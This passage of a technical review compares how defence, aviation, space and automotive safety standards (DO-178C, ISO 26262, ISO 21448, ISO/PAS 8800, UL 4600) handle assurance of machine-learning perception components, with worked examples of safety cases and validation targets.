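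The directive does not state how much of this evidence is enough. The Ministry considers it neither possible nor appropriate to prescribe how projects should resolve the differences between AI and ordinary software. It calls the resulting uncertainty "assurance risk" and forbids projects to adopt AI where this risk is too high, but it lets the project and those who approve it decide what is too high. This is reasonable for a directive that covers everything from office software to weapons, though two teams with the same detector and the same test results could reach opposite decisions.

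If AI replaces a human decision, the Ministry says the project may be able to argue that the AI adds no more risk than the person did. A navy that already inspects its pipelines with piloted vehicles could count the pilots' collisions per 1,000 km and require the detector to do no worse. This gives the project a target without a full specification of "pipe". The comparison should cover the same routes. Even then, an average can hide a difference in the pattern of errors, because pilots tend to make different mistakes from one another, while every vehicle would have the same detector and could hit the pipe on the same kind of seabed.

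The Ministry acknowledges in a cover note that the directive is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

### From claim to evidence in a safety case

A project that must show that its data meet the intent of a requirement needs a way to set out the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) had already produced templates for this at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, under contract to the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their five templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes over time. They describe the templates as scaffolding for the user's own reasoning, so a team cannot just fill in the blanks.

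Each template breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. A "side claim" explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. Engineers also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and either answer them or record the doubt that remains.

The sensor template starts with the claim "Sensor has property P". For the pipeline vehicle, P might be that the sensor marks the pipe to within half a metre in the stated conditions. Engineers first set aside questions about the ordinary parts of the sensor, such as whether the camera withstands the cold, because they can test those parts on a bench. They then support the claim about the learned component with evidence from how the team developed it and from real and simulated trials.

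The development evidence has to support four further claims, which are that the algorithm is suitable, the software tools are trustworthy, the data are adequate and the training process was sound. Adequate data must be diverse, validated and sufficient in quantity, and must contain the relevant features. Bloomfield and colleagues list several defeaters, including that irrelevant features dominate the algorithm. For example, engineers might suspect that the pipeline detector relies on the ridge of sand beside the pipe, and they could test this on images with the ridge edited out.

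Test results are at the bottom of the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a network that finds traffic lights with a recall of 0.87, which supports the claim that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. But the engineers also need to claim that the lights in the dataset are representative of those on the road, and the recall figure does not support that. They would need the same claim about pipelines.

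Bloomfield and colleagues accept a rate of 20 images per second on a standard public dataset as good evidence of a network's speed, because speed usually does not depend on what the images show. They consider the network's accuracy on the same dataset unlikely to support a claim about its accuracy in a particular application, because public datasets are unlikely to be representative of that application.

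They also show how two sensors might support a stronger claim than one. If two cameras each miss 15 percent of vehicles and their misses are independent, both will miss about 2 percent of vehicles (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). Engineers have to justify the assumption of independence, which is often the weak point. Suppose two cameras on the pipeline vehicle each miss 15 percent of the pipe, but 10 percent of the pipe is buried and invisible to both. Both will then miss at least 10 percent of the pipe, rather than about 2 percent.

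The side claim that combines the development evidence with the trials is the hardest part. The idea is that good development gives engineers some confidence in advance, which successful trials then increase. Bloomfield and colleagues call this step "extremely important and technically challenging". In their table of defeaters, they suggest further research as part of the response to the lack of validated models for inferring a sensor's reliability, and as the only response to the difficulty of combining performance metrics. They tested the templates in workshops with defence staff and experts from the US and Germany. Such workshops are a good way to find missing doubts, but they do not show that a completed case would predict how a sensor performs.

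### Traceability and coverage in aviation

Aviation defines more exactly when software is finished. Engineers generally develop airborne software to the standard DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. They first assess how badly a failure would affect the aircraft and assign a development assurance level: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect).

At levels A to C, engineers must trace every requirement down to the code and every piece of code back to a requirement. This shows that the program does everything it should and that nobody has added code without a purpose. Engineers also measure structural coverage by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and recording which parts of the code the tests exercise. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement, and level B requires them to take every decision both ways. At level A, engineers must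 also show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome. If a statement never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Both checks lose most of their value for a neural network. Many networks consist mainly of units that compute

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x values come from the image or from earlier units, and training has set the weights w and the constant b. A short program can repeat this calculation for every unit. Engineers can trace each line of the program to a requirement such as "multiply the input by the weight". They cannot trace the fact that one weight is 0.037 and not 0.041 to anything the vehicle has to do. In the words of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator by the two standards bodies' joint committee, the low-level design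 that the machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

Structural coverage is easy to achieve but uninformative. A single image of exposed pipe in clear water will run every statement in the loop, so statement coverage reaches 100 percent before anyone has tested the detector on buried pipe. A stricter target would require every unit to output zero in some tests and a positive number in others. A modest set of images might achieve this too, without showing how the units behave in combination. Testing every combination would be impractical, because 1,000 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, combinations of zero and positive outputs.

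### Starting with less critical functions

The simplest way around the problem is to use the network only where the rules are less strict. At level D, DO-178C does not require engineers to trace requirements down to the code or measure structural coverage. They can test a network against its high-level requirements, much as they would test any other program at that level. Designers can also make a function less critical by adding an independent conventional safeguard, like the echo sounder on the pipeline vehicle. But the network can then do only jobs in which its failure has a minor effect.

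The joint committee hopes to raise the limit to level C with a new standard, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. The draft they presented in August 2025 treats the model and the data processing around it as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". Engineers would set requirements for its performance, data and training process. They would then build the trained model into software or hardware and apply the existing standards to that. The effect of a failure would determine how many of the draft's objectives they had to meet.

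The first issue covers only supervised learning in models that do not change after training, such as a frozen pipeline detector. It leaves out information security and human factors. Engineers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The committee says this limit guards against the uncertainty that comes with new technology.

According to the presentation, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This makes the evidence manageable, because engineers can agree on a maximum error rate and test whether the component exceeds it. It also makes some errors part of the accepted behaviour, whereas a conventional program that gave the wrong answer on 3 percent of its inputs would have a bug. But the claim is too strong if the threshold applies to average accuracy, which can be the same whether the misses are scattered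 or fall in one long gap. Bloomfield and colleagues list this doubt, that metrics may fail to measure safety, and respond that engineers should justify the link between the two.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first engineers to use the standard may not have them.

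### The European regulator's rules

A standard becomes useful for certification when a regulator accepts it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the problem much as the committee does. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next. It asks instead for evidence that the system performs its intended function within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, monitoring in service, and controls on data collection, selection and labelling.

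The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. For tools used by approved organisations, EASA distinguishes between outputs that somebody fully and independently checks and outputs that people use in safety-related work without such a check. Formal qualification of the tool may be unnecessary in the first case. For example, a network that marks possible corrosion in images would need little evidence if an inspector examined every image anyway, but much more if the inspector looked only at the marked ones.

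None of this is a binding set of rules for AI yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. The comment period closed in March, and EASA had not published its responses by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

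Ryan describes the first proposal as covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. An aircraft that followed an overland pipeline with nobody supervising it in real time would belong to a higher category, which EASA calls advanced automation. So far, the only guidance for that category is a draft that EASA (2026) released in June. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The closest flying equivalent of the pipeline vehicle is therefore among the cases for which European rules are least developed.

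### The European space handbook

European space agencies and companies share a set of engineering standards written by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). In November 2024, ECSS published a handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, which gives guidance on developing, verifying and validating learned functions. ECSS standards become binding when a customer writes them into a contract, but its handbooks are advisory, so a space agency that wants a particular kind of evidence for a neural network still has to agree it with the supplier.

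Representative data can be even harder to get in space than on the seabed. Suppose a network has to guide one satellite towards another that nobody has photographed at close range in orbit. Engineers would have to train it largely on computer-generated images or photographs of a laboratory mock-up. Such data calls for caution because, as the UK Ministry of Defence points out, AI may respond to different features from those a person would notice.

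### What can stand in for a specification?

Defence and aviation programmes replace detailed requirements in broadly the same way, with requirements for the data, a controlled training process, and tests across the operating envelope. Space customers can ask for the same things by contract. The fields differ more in how they handle the remaining doubt. In US defence, an official can accept a recorded risk. In UK defence, the project has to argue that its data and training meet the intent of the requirement, and reject the use of AI if that argument is too uncertain. The aviation committee limits how much harm the component could do if the argument is wrong.

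Suppose the pipeline detector finds the pipe in 97 percent of images from five pipelines that it has never seen. The US Navy could accept it for the fuel line if the echo sounder were fitted and an official of the right rank signed for any work left undone. A British project would also have to explain why those five pipelines represent the one at its base. Under the draft aviation standard, an equivalent detector in an aircraft would be eligible only if its failure could have no effect worse than "major", however good the explanation.

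The aviation limit is the safest of these approaches because it gives some protection even if the five pipelines are unrepresentative. But it does this by keeping learned components out of the most critical functions, so it offers no way to qualify a detector whose mistakes could bring down an aircraft.

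## What does the SOTIF standard add, and what does it leave open?

Aircraft designers can keep neural networks out of the most critical functions because aircraft already fly without them. Carmakers have less choice, because a camera-based emergency brake has to recognise pedestrians and nobody has found a reliable way to do that with hand-written rules.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a loose wire or a programming error, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian without any malfunction. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such cases in a separate standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the function itself is inadequate.

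### ISO 26262 and learned components

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm) and controllability (how easily the driver or other people could prevent the harm). These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Engineers label events below level A "quality management" (QM), and these need no special safety measures. The ASIL determines which development techniques ISO recommends.

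In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) checked how well these techniques suit learned components. The 2011 edition listed 34 techniques for individual software units, and about 40 percent of them did not apply at all. One forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, but a set of weights has no variable names. Engineers could adapt others, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read through a program together. Techniques that treat the component as a black box, such as testing boundary values, applied unchanged. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged to the lower ASILs, so fewer were available for components whose failure would be most dangerous.

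A more basic problem is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can fully specify each component. Salay and colleagues thought this may be impossible in principle for perception functions, and recommended relaxing the requirement for them. Engineers could still write partial specifications. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would remove some false detections. A similar rule for the pipeline detector could reject any "pipe" twice as wide as the one on the map, though it would not help when the detector misses the pipe.

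They doubted that better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they wanted ISO to require safeguards such as a second recogniser trained on different data. They also advised against allowing "end-to-end" networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands, because these networks have no stable parts to assess separately. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) later proposed adapting every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, but concluded that understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy".

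In 2017, Salay and colleagues recommended broadening the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard, which covered only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". They had in mind drivers who stop paying attention because they trust the automation too much. ISO 21448 makes a similar change by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition.

### From insufficiency to harm

ISO (2022) describes how harm can arise without a fault. The harm starts with a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of specification or performance that can contribute to a hazard. For example, a specification might omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range might be too short. The insufficiency has no effect until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, a circumstance in which the insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour. If the insufficiency is in one component, the immediate result is an "output insufficiency",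 such as a missed sign, which may or may not affect what the vehicle does.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles in series production, but the same description fits the pipeline vehicle. The detector was trained on few images of buried pipe, which is the functional insufficiency. A buried stretch is the triggering condition, the missing detection is the output insufficiency, and the hazardous behaviour might be a turn in the wrong direction. Engineers can intervene at several points by collecting more images, keeping the vehicle away from buried pipe, or changing what the autopilot does when detections stop.

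The SOTIF standard also covers foreseeable misuse. For example, a driver who is supposed to supervise the system may fall asleep and be unable to correct a steering error that the system makes. Deliberate attacks are out of scope and are covered by a separate standard.

### The four areas

ISO published a first version of the standard as a specification in 2019. In that version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), engineers sort scenarios by whether they are safe and whether anybody knows about them. For an emergency braking camera, the four areas might contain:

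| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian at noon, whom the camera detected in tests | Area 2: a pedestrian whom low sun hides from the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested street that the camera would handle | Area 3: an untested pattern of shadows that would make the car brake |

Engineers reduce the known unsafe area by improving the function or restricting its use. They reduce the unknown unsafe area by finding the scenarios in it, which then become known. ISO wants them to shrink the unknown unsafe area as far as possible "with an acceptable level of effort" and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

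Retraining the network can also make safe scenarios unsafe, for instance if it learns to cope with low sun but starts to miss pedestrians at dusk. Under ISO's 2019 edition, engineers retest the known triggering conditions for every release and document complete testing for any version that goes into production. They may test less if they can justify it, but this is hard after retraining.

### A camera facing low sun

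Suppose a car has an automatic emergency brake that relies on a camera and a neural network. The engineers first specify the function, including the speeds at which it works, how hard it may brake and the known limits of the camera.

They then identify the hazards. Glare could make the network detect an obstacle that is not there, causing the car to brake sharply and be hit from behind. Glare could also hide a real pedestrian. The engineers consider the severity and controllability of each event, as they would under ISO 26262, but they do not assign an ASIL. If harm is possible, they set an acceptance criterion and look for causes.

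ISO recommends searching for these in two directions. Starting from the camera, engineers know that too much light saturates the image sensor, so they look for scenes with strong light. Starting from the environment, they go through conditions such as weather, glare and road layout, and ask how each could affect the system. Engineers would find low sun either way, but starting from the environment might also lead them to wet roads that reflect it.

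Next they change the design, for example by adding a radar, moving the camera, limiting the braking or handing control to the driver. In ISO's example, the afternoon sun blinds a camera, and the system carries on with reduced authority, using radar and other sensors. Limiting the braking makes a false alarm less dangerous for the car behind, but also makes the brake less useful when a pedestrian really is in the road.

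Low sun is a fairly easy triggering condition to manage because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, without relying on the network to detect the glare.

### How far does the car have to drive?

The engineers also need a validation target, a measurable result that supports the claim that they have met the acceptance criterion. In an annex to the 2019 edition, ISO derives one for false braking from accident statistics. ISO reasons that owners of cars with the brake should face no greater risk of a rear-end collision than people normally accept without it.

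The calculation gives a distance

D = P × Cₐ × N × K / A,

where N is the number of cars, K is the average distance that each travels per year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions per year. Cₐ is a safety margin, and P is the probability that a false braking leads to a collision. ISO does the calculation separately for each speed limit.

To estimate P, engineers simulate two cars travelling at the same speed. They draw the gap between the cars and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions, make the first car brake for no reason, and record whether the cars collide. Suppose 500 of 10,000 simulated runs end in a collision, so P is 0.05. Suppose also that a country has 10 million cars, that each travels 12,000 km a year, and that there are 60,000 relevant collisions. Cars then travel 2 million km per collision. With a safety margin of 2, the target is

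D = 0.05 × 2 × 2,000,000 km = 200,000 km.

A car that brakes falsely once every 200,000 km would cause a collision about once every 4 million km. These collisions would add half the existing collision rate on top of it, so a car that only just met the target could have 50 percent more rear-end collisions unless the brake prevented enough others to compensate. A single run of 200,000 km without a false braking would give only about 63 percent confidence that the car meets the target.

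Engineers can shorten the test if the hazard arises only in certain scenarios. If false braking happens only when the sun is low and ahead, and those conditions make up 2 percent of the distance cars travel, 4,000 km of driving into low sun would be equivalent to 200,000 km of ordinary driving. But if the shadows of bridges also make the network report obstacles, the shorter test could miss that problem.

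A longer test can miss conditions too. ISO's example data collection plan has 50 percent of the driving by day, 35 percent at night and 15 percent at dusk, with separate shares for rain, fog, snow and other weather. The plan has no share for the direction of the sun, so a team could meet every quota with the sun mostly behind the car. ISO suggests adding situations that follow from the sensor's limitations, and a competent team would add low sun, but it could not add a condition it did not know about.

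The annex does not set a target for missed pedestrians, presumably because a driver is still responsible for braking. In a car without a driver, a miss would be the main hazard. If human drivers hit a pedestrian once every 50 million km, and half of the network's misses led to a collision, the same formula without a safety margin would allow one miss every 25 million km. (These figures are also invented.) ISO acknowledges that driving such distances can be impractical, and lets developers replace some of the driving with simulation.

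### Deciding on release

Before release, reviewers check whether the tests covered the specified uses and the known triggering conditions, and whether the vehicle can reach a safe state when necessary. Under the 2019 edition, they can recommend acceptance if the tests were sufficient and revealed no behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. They can recommend conditional acceptance if such behaviour appeared but there is evidence that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise they recommend rejection.

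In one of ISO's examples, a radar-based brake responds to manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans. After the engineers have worked on these problems, the car still brakes for a moving drinks can. They accept this because a can seldom rolls in front of a car. The decision is reasonable, but the engineers can make it only because they can describe the triggering condition and judge how often it occurs.

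The 2022 edition extended the standard from driver assistance to all levels of automation. ISO also added a clause on monitoring vehicles after sale, which matters for learned components because their fixed weights won't adapt to changes on the roads that may occur.

### What ISO tells developers about machine learning

ISO 21448 clearly covers learned components. In a table of hazard sources, ISO assigns the "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to the standard, and the introduction mentions machine learning when discussing poor perception and lack of robustness. A carmaker therefore cannot exclude a network from the analysis by arguing that it has no fault.

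The SOTIF standard gives little specific advice on machine learning. None of the 34 definitions in the 2022 edition is for a training set, a label or a trained model, and none of the main clauses is about data. The 2019 edition had a two-page annex on offline training, which is training that finishes before the vehicle enters service. In the 2022 edition, the advice on machine learning is in Annex D, whose 20 pages cover several special topics, including communication between vehicles and their surroundings.

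All the standard's annexes are informative, so developers can claim compliance without following them. In the 2019 edition, most of the main text was informative too. Only the objectives of each step were binding, and developers could comply by arguing that they had met them. This flexibility lets a team use methods that did not exist when ISO wrote the standard. But two teams could both claim compliance even if one has 50 training images of pedestrians in low sun and the other has 50,000.

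### The size of the unknown area

ISO calls the four areas a "mental model" and suggests imagining the size of each as its share of the scenarios. It gives no unit for measuring these sizes, so a team cannot report, for example, that it has reduced the unknown unsafe area from 8 percent to 2 percent.

A test drive instead measures how often unsafe scenarios occur. Suppose a car has 100 unknown triggering conditions for false braking, and each occurs once every 10 million km. Together they cause one false braking every 100,000 km. In a 200,000 km test, engineers would find about two of the conditions. If they fixed both, 98 would remain, and the car would still brake falsely about once every 102,000 km.

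A second car might have only one such condition, which occurs once every 100,000 km. The test would again produce about two false brakings, but fixing their cause would solve the whole problem. The engineers could tell the cars apart by checking whether the false brakings shared a cause. That is difficult with a neural network, because the recorded images show what was in front of the camera but not which feature the network responded to.

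The rate of harm arguably matters more than the number of undiscovered causes. If the test drives represent real use, a low enough rate is good evidence of safety even when many rare conditions remain undiscovered. But the rate may change when the carmaker sells the car in another country, where some of those conditions may be common.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) reviewed 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. It identified unknown scenarios as one of the main challenges and found no unified criteria for judging how well SOTIF measures work. Without these criteria, two companies could examine the same car and disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Several of the proposed methods had not been validated in real traffic.

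### Triggering conditions without a description

Engineers can derive some triggering conditions from physics. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, from the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA, contains models of how sensors work and test scenarios derived from them. One group of radar scenarios covers large differences in the strength of the signal from a target. Engineers can treat low sun the same way, because they understand how bright light affects an image sensor.

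No comparable model shows which image features a network has learned to depend on. If the pipeline detector relies on the ridge of sand beside the pipe, a flat seabed is a triggering condition even when the camera takes a clear picture of it. Someone who suspects this can easily write down "no ridge beside the pipe" as a condition. Other conditions may be combinations of texture, brightness and angle that people have no words for.

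In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and ISO identifies the triggering condition as "the circumstance which leads to the misidentification of the road sign". This describes the condition only by its effect, so engineers could not use it to plan a test. They would need to know what was unusual about the sign, the light or the background.

Patel and colleagues describe a framework that searches for dangerous scenarios using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most dangerous ones found so far. Such a search may find failures that no engineer would have guessed, but it can vary only what the simulation includes. For example, it won't reveal that mussels on a pipe cause detection errors if the simulator doesn't include mussels.

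### Safety concerns for deep networks

Four Bosch researchers have tried to make the search for insufficiencies more systematic. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, start one step earlier than ISO does, with the reasons why a network has a functional insufficiency. They list 14 of these "safety concerns" in four groups:

| Source | Safety concerns |
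|---|---|
| The open world | Engineers cannot fully specify the operating envelope; the data do not cover it; conditions change over time |
| The data | Information leaks between training and test sets; labels are poor; the data are biased; the data come from a different setting or sensor |
| The network | Training choices have side effects; uncertainty estimates are unreliable; small changes in the input alter the output; people cannot understand how the network reaches its output |
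| The evaluation | Intentions, specification and implementation differ; metrics ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown |

The list is useful because the same wrong output can have different sources and need different remedies. The pipeline detector might miss a pipe because the training data contained few buried pipes, in which case engineers should collect more images of them. Or it might find the pipe in one frame and lose it in the next because the brightness changed slightly. More images of buried pipes would probably not help then, but combining several frames might.

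Data leakage is a particular risk in pipeline surveys. If engineers divide the frames of one video at random, nearly identical pictures of the same stretch of pipe will end up in both the training and test sets. The detector can then score highly because the test pictures nearly match ones it was trained on. Testing only on pipelines that were kept out of the training set would prevent this.

Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant property of the operating envelope. They suggest partly addressing this by recording data in many real situations, so that the data include details nobody specified. For the pipeline detector, surveys of several real pipelines would therefore be better than a large number of images from one test tank. More varied data should reduce the number of unknown triggering conditions, but engineers would still not know how many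 were left.

The researchers also point out that unknown scenarios are a problem for every automated driving system, with or without a neural network. But they treat the difficulty of understanding a network as a separate safety concern, because engineers must then rely mostly on statistical tests.

The list of 14 concerns describes problems and deliberately leaves most solutions to others, since a remedy depends on the system around the network. It therefore works well for checking that a team has considered the main sources of error, but it does not show which concern contributes most to the risk of a particular car.

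### Perception parts with no safety rating

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by four Qualcomm engineers, argues against leaving a learned component out of the SOTIF analysis just because it has only a QM rating under ISO 26262, as some teams may do. Its case study is a motorway driving feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. A perception component determines whether the car is on a suitable road.

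In the case study, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway. The component wrongly places it on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then leaves its lane and hits something. The engineers rated the event 2 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 4 for exposure and 2 out of 3 for controllability, which gives QM under ISO 26262. They noted that the driver is responsible for using the feature only on suitable roads.

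The SOTIF analysis had the same severity and controllability ratings but a different result. Both ratings were above zero, so the engineers had to assess the remaining risk even if exposure was low. For the example, they assumed the risk was too high and required the car to confirm its location with several kinds of sensor.

The example shows convincingly that a QM rating does not justify skipping the SOTIF analysis, but the numerical requirements that follow are less convincing. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and a 1 percent error rate would allow 1,800 mistakes. The two limits are compatible only if a long run of wrong outputs counts as one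 mistake.

The engineers also give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one mistake every ten hours is one every 1,000 km, so to meet the target, no more than one mistake in 1,000 could lead to an undesired event. They present the requirements as a proof of concept and report no tests to support this ratio. A real project would need such tests, because the ratio depends on how often drivers notice the mistake in time.

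The case study uses the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, and a newer ISO document that supplements both.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. According to the scope in its British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers output insufficiencies of AI elements as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It deals mainly with machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

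Its largest addition concerns data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* explains that developers manage a data set through its own life cycle, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance. They also analyse the data for gaps that could affect safety, and link each AI safety requirement to data requirements, in both directions.

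For the emergency braking camera, one safety requirement might be to detect pedestrians when the sun is within 10 degrees of the camera's line of sight. The matching data requirement might call for 5,000 images of pedestrians in these conditions, taken in 20 towns on wet and dry roads. A reviewer could check whether the images exist and ask why 20 towns are enough. The team with only 50 images of low sun would find its choice harder to defend than under ISO 21448 alone. The figure of 5,000 is invented, however, and a real team would still have to justify whatever number it chose.

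Developers also have to monitor the AI in service, respond to unacceptable risks and approve a modified system again before releasing it.

These additions largely fill the gap on data sets, at least procedurally. They do less to address the unknown area, because developers cannot check a data set for a property that nobody has identified.

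## What does UL 4600 ask of machine learning, and where does it stop?

A carmaker that follows ISO 21448 has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard gives little guidance on how to judge that argument. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, deals mainly with such arguments. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, explained in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that UL 4600 standardises the safety case, not the product.

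### A small safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Fratrik and Nneji (2020) turn these into three questions: what "safe" means, why the developer thinks the vehicle is safe, and where the data are. Both are from Edge Case Research, which helped develop UL 4600.

Suppose a developer claims that a driverless van will stop at stop signs. The argument is that a neural network detects each sign from 80 metres away, and that the van can stop within that distance. At 20 metres per second, the van travels 20 metres during a one-second delay before braking, then 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking at 4 m/s², for a total of 70 metres. The evidence is test results for the network and the brakes.

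Writing the argument down makes it easier for a reviewer to find weak steps. For example, the developer may have tested the brakes only on dry roads. If rain halves the deceleration to 2 m/s², the van needs 20 + 100 = 120 metres to stop and would pass the sign, even though the network detected it in time. The test results are correct, but they do not support the claim in wet weather.

### Prompts and assessors

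Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit standards organisation, began discussing UL 4600 in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A panel of 31 experts from developers, insurers, universities, government and a consumer group later approved it.

Each clause of UL 4600 contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", which are topics for the developer to consider. UL grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The topics range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that developers need to address only the topics relevant to their vehicle, and that the lists help them avoid missing one. UL (2023) treats the lists as incomplete and expects design teams to add to them.

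A developer can exclude a difficult condition from the operating envelope, but must argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow, but snow can still fall unexpectedly during a trip. The developer therefore argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and gives evidence that such stops will be rare enough.

The same rule would improve a safety case for the pipeline vehicle, because an operator who excluded buried pipe would also have to show that, if the vehicle met some anyway, it could recognise that it had lost the pipe and end the mission safely. UL intends the standard for many autonomous products that move, including farm and mining vehicles and small drones. But the first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), has extensive prompts only for light road vehicles, so a team working underwater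 would have to write its own prompts about currents and mussels.

Experts within the development team assess the technical content of the finished case, and an independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each part can be traced to the others. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by Koopman, one of the standard's principal contributors, the assessor does not have to come from outside the company, though he encourages companies to use an outside firm. A company that conforms gets no special certificate.

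UL published the first edition on 1 April 2020 and originally expected to update the standard about once a year. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for hazards, sensors, object tracking and assessment. The third added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent. The current text therefore predates ISO/PAS 8800.

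### Indicators from the field

Some safety problems become apparent only when a system operates in the real world, as the National Academies committee notes. Under UL 4600, developers therefore attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to the claims in the safety case. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

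For example, the van's developer might claim that the network detects at least 999 of every 1,000 stop signs by the time the van is 80 metres away. If the van carries a map of known signs, it can count late detections. A rate of five per 1,000 would show the claim is false, probably long before a collision did. Fratrik and Nneji recommend that developers find and fix the root cause, which may lie in the training data. They also recommend indicators for the safety case's assumptions, such as how often it rains where the van operates.

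An indicator of this kind needs a second source of information. The van uses its map, and the inspection vehicle could use a map of the pipeline. If workers put up a temporary stop sign that is not on the van's map and the network misses it, the van will not count the miss. The developer could have people review a sample of the video, but they would find rare misses slowly.

### Machine learning in UL 4600

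In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) listed problems that are also difficult for the other frameworks: missing requirements, training data that are hard to validate, and no insight into the design. Section 8.5 of UL 4600 covers three broad machine learning topics: training and test data, robustness to variation in the data, and evidence of rigour.

UL 4600 requires developers to consider the effects of inaccurate, incomplete or biased data, including training data, and of inaccurate simulations. A high test score would not be enough for the van's developer, who would also need to argue in the safety case that the training and test images are suitable for the streets where the van will drive. In ISO 21448, by contrast, most of the advice on machine learning is in an annex that developers don't have to follow.

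UL 4600 does not set the number of images, the maximum error rate or the type of network. It states that it sets no performance criteria, no pass or fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no required technology. One developer could argue that 5,000 images of stop signs are enough and another that 500,000 are needed, and the standard gives the assessor no figure for deciding between them.

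This was a sensible choice in 2020, when the industry had not settled on a technology or a way to test it. A fixed number of images would also be arbitrary, since 5,000 varied images may be more useful than 500,000 frames from one street. But the choice leaves developers to find both the method and the numbers elsewhere.

UL 4600 also omits human supervision. Suppose a vehicle that should never hand over control to its passenger does so with three seconds' warning. UL 4600 covers the mistaken handover, but not whether three seconds is long enough for the passenger to take over. A developer therefore cannot use UL 4600 to show that a human driver will catch the network's mistakes.

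### Filling the space with AMLAS

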